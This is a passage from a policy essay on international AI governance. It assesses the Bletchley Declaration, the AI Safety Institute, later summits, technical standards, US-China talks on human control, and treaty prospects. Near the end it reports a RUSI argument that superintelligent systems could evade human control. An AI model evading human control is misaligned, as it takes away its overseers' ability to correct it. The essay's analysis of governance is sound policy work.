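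In July 2025 China also went beyond existing forums by proposing a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised that it would respect sovereignty and uphold equality, and spoke openly of using China's "first mover advantage" to build consensus. Hüsch had warned of something close to this two years earlier, and had expected such language to appeal to other states.

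The United States and China have since begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

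The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

These accounts can all be true, and the leaders may have settled more in private than either side announced. But "human control" could mean that an officer approves each strike, that engineers can shut a model down, or that the state decides what AI may do. Wu had used much the same language at Bletchley three years earlier, so repeating it in Shenzhen did little to narrow the meaning. Hüsch's advice to ask for details applies here, though Bessent at least specified a kind of decision. The two governments will also need to define "incident"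 for the incident channel, because they could easily disagree about what counts as one.

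## The Bletchley Declaration and what the summit could achieve

When Liam Byrne asked about a global regime for AI regulation, Hüsch told the Foreign Affairs Committee that she saw no chance of an international treaty "any time in the immediate future", though she wanted countries to keep talking. When he asked about a global hub at the end of the hearing, she said she would appreciate an international body that dealt with regulation and met regularly, but she did not think its exact form was decisive. She thought governments already had plenty of groups and meetings, and that more would crowd full calendars and end up "duplicating efforts", so she preferred to give the existing ones enough money and staff.

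She did not say which of them most needed the money. But when Henry Smith asked earlier what Britain could contribute, she stressed funding and staff for international work on technical standards, such as the work at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers and countries work together. Hüsch's example was a phone that works abroad. Engineers from companies and governments agree, for instance, on which radio frequencies a phone will use and how it will identify itself to a network. If a Korean manufacturer and a Portuguese network operator both follow the specification, they don't need to negotiate with each other.

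Hüsch thought standards were often easier to negotiate than political or legal frameworks, because people see them as technical. But she warned that they are "never free of values" and that China had recognised their importance. Britain had set up a standards hub as part of its national AI strategy, and she mentioned a new Oxford study that assessed it favourably.

For AI, a standard might specify how to test whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen: what the testers ask, how many attempts they make and how they score the answers. Laboratories in two countries could then compare their results. The choice of pass mark depends on values, since a strict one will also block some legitimate biology.

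The comparison with phones is imperfect. Manufacturers follow phone standards because a phone that cannot connect is useless, but a chatbot that fails a safety standard still works and sells. Someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, therefore has to give AI developers a reason to comply.

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's participants agreed that the world needed common safety standards that scientists could measure. One suggestion was that governments could limit how often a system may fail or surprise its users. The participants left this and several other ambitious proposals for later meetings.

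### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is just over a thousand words long. It begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to the risks of systems already used in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. The governments listed fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important".

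The Bletchley Declaration addresses frontier AI only later in the text. It divides the dangers into intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The Bletchley Declaration names risks from existing uses of AI, but its agenda covers only frontier risk. An article published by the British Foreign Policy Group was wrong to describe the threats from existing uses as "conspicuous by their absence" from the Declaration, though that description is closer to the truth about the agenda. Under the agenda, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each country would develop its own policies to deal with them. These policies would include more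 transparency from developers, ways to measure and test what models can do, and more expertise inside government.

Most of the harms on Hüsch's list were therefore recognised but given no programme of their own. The governments left the broad range of AI risks to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". This is close to what she had recommended, except that nobody promised those forums any money.

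Developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety under the Declaration, and they should meet it through testing, evaluation and other suitable measures. The governments also encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. But no company was a party to the Declaration, and the governments did not say what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

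The governments also asked little of themselves. At Bletchley they "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", whereas a treaty usually sets out what its parties must do and how they formally consent to it. They set no deadline beyond an intention to meet again in 2024, and created no body to check progress. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, and each country may adapt its policies to its "national circumstances". The governments did not define "safe" or say how anyone would recognise an "unusually powerful" system. It would have been hard to accuse a government of breaking its word if it did nothing after Bletchley except attend the next summit. New Zealand therefore took on few obligations when it joined in October 2024.

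### Whether vagueness was a fault

John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Science in Parliament that the Declaration might be "largely symbolic". He objected more to its lack of structure than to its lack of legal force. The governments had stretched "safety" to cover everything from avoiding catastrophe to securing human rights and meeting the UN's development goals, and somebody still had to turn that list into effective regulation. His point qualifies Hüsch's criticism of the agenda, because adding current harms to the text made it broader without helping officials decide what to do first.

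Nick Bostrom had advised the MPs to accept some vagueness. He wanted an early statement that AI should benefit all of humanity, even if it had no "regulatory teeth", together with a few narrow agreements on dangers such as biological weapons. He did not think anyone could write a 200-page plan for governing AI globally, because the technology would be "a different beast one year from now". The Bletchley summit produced the kind of statement he wanted but fell further short on the narrow agreements, since the governments named biotechnology as a concern without agreeing on anything a model must not do.

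Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gave the fullest defence of the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that the Declaration was thin on detail. He also thought "summit" may have been the wrong word for what was more of a conference, because it suggests leaders arguing until four in the morning over a binding text. But he compared Bletchley with no meeting at all, since nobody had offered to hold a better one. He argued that the pioneers of the internet had held no such conversation about security, and that people still suffer cyber attacks as a result. He also expected the dates of the next summits to push officials and companies to get work done.

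Martin compares the summit with doing nothing, which is fair to the hosts but sets a low bar. Hüsch instead asked whether the same officials and money would have done more good in existing organisations.

Martin defended the summit, but his view of its agenda was closer to Hüsch's than that might suggest. He wrote that governments had once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They put effort into a catastrophe that hardly materialised and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind large-scale theft and disruption. This example supports the fear that one risk crowds out another better than anything Hüsch offered the committee. It is still an analogy, and it depends on AI's extreme risks turning out to be equally remote.

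### Testing, and the scientific report

On the second day, 11 governments and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on testing new models before release. According to the chair's summary, the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and the governments would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". The agreement did not require companies to get government approval before releasing their products, although Felipe Thomaz, a marketing scholar at Oxford, told Science in Parliament that they would now need it. He called this a triumph of lobbying because small competitors would struggle to get approval.

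Participants did discuss something like the system Thomaz described. Some suggested that governments might presume models, at least those above a certain level of capability, to be dangerous until their developers proved them safe. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to write the existing voluntary commitments into law. All of these proposals went on the list for future summits.

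The governments also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead the writing, and an advisory panel would include representatives of the participating countries. Robert Trager compared the report to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give governments an agreed account of the evidence, but said that Bengio would have to work faster. Bengio did work faster, and an interim version appeared in time for the next summit in May 2024, followed by the first full report in January 2025. Corneliu Bjola had told the MPs that summits are useful because they give people a common language for the risks, and the report is probably the best example of that from Bletchley.

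### Was the institute a duplicate?

Hüsch had mentioned the rumoured AI Safety Institute alongside "other international fora", but it turned out to be a national body. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Companies at the summit promised to let the institute test their models before release.

The institute was therefore a poor example of the duplication she feared. She objected to extra meetings, whereas the institute gave the government its own technical staff. The chair's summary mentions the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as sources of evidence and policy guidance, which differs from examining an unreleased model. Other countries then set up institutes too, and some test the same systems, but a second test can catch problems the first one missed.

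Alex Connock of Oxford's Saïd Business School thought that the institute could partly reduce the danger from malicious users, but that this would get harder as people learned to run and adapt language models on a laptop.

The institute's purpose has also narrowed. At Bletchley the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This took the institute further from Hüsch's priorities, since she had named discrimination first among her short-term risks. However, its researchers worked on the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which are directly relevant to her concern about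 manipulation.

Her warning fits the summits much better. The chair's summary mentions parallel work at the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, as well as a separate series of meetings on military AI. By 2026 the list was longer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a G7 summit at Évian in June where leaders discussed regulation with AI executives over lunch, a new commission that pairs chief executives with heads of state, and a UN forum on AI. Unlike a large foreign ministry, a small one can't send somebody to all of these and has to choose.

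### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The first follow-up summit, in Seoul, kept most of the Bletchley countries together. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. Sixteen AI companies also promised at the summit to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The promise was voluntary, but California and New York have since written similar duties into law, so at least one idea from the summits has become binding, though not through a treaty.

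The Paris summit in February 2025 was far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries according to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg. Its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI was signed by 62 countries, but not by Britain or the United States. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The first objection would apply equally well to the Declaration that Britain had promoted 15 months earlier. RUSI concluded that the Paris summit, which was supposed to continue building consensus on safety, had instead revealed "deep fractures in international AI governance".

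That August, in *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?*, Hüsch (2025) called Bletchley "a success in putting London and AI safety on the international agenda" but considered the legacy of the summits unclear. She did not assess the Declaration's text or discuss what it left out. She called the Paris summit "a sobering event" because it showed how hard it was for the main AI powers to agree. She wrote that observers saw Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration as a strong concession to the new Trump administration.

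The paper also explains why she would not expect much from a declaration alone. She counts diplomacy among five sources of leadership in AI, alongside economic power, innovation, adoption and regulation, but argues that it cannot make a country a leader without support from one of the others. She writes that, without binding commitments, the voluntary principles countries developed under Japanese leadership are fragile under economic and national pressure. The same reasoning applies to Bletchley, although she does not draw the comparison. She is more positive about Britain's practical work, and cites the country as a middle power that leads on AI safety.

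India hosted the next meeting in Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. By then, the word "safety" no longer appeared in the names of the summits or the British institute.

Some researchers still saw promise in such meetings if they became more technical. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Campos and Touzet (2025) point to the Geneva conference of 1955, where governments shared knowledge about the safe civilian use of nuclear technology. They credit it with drawing attention to nuclear safety and helping to create a forum for discussion during the Cold War. The precedent supports Martin's view that a conference can matter without producing law. But governments in 1955 controlled most of the knowledge they shared, while much of the knowledge about AI belongs to competing companies.

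### The prospects for a treaty

Carissa Véliz, another Oxford philosopher, wrote in Science in Parliament that the summit would count as a success if it eventually led to an adequate and binding international agreement on AI ethics, and as a failure if it left only "a few nice photos" and a toothless declaration.

In September 2024, less than a year after Hüsch's prediction, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty contradicts her prediction only if the prediction is taken literally, because she was answering a question about a global regime. The treaty does not include China, and it leaves governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. The summit contributed little to it, as participants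 at Bletchley merely welcomed negotiations that were already under way. An existing organisation with its own lawyers and procedures produced the treaty, which lends some support to her advice about where to put resources.

Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, though some people now want far more than anyone proposed in 2023. In June 2026 RUSI published a commentary in favour of banning superintelligent AI, meaning systems vastly more capable than humans in every domain. Its argument was that such systems could evade human control and would undermine Britain's sovereignty and national security.

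Governments that want a global agreement could work through the UN, whose forum on AI will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. That would suit Hüsch's preference for existing institutions, but she had warned the MPs that China and Russia had been very successful at using the UN to pursue their own aims. Brookings reports that China also wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI.
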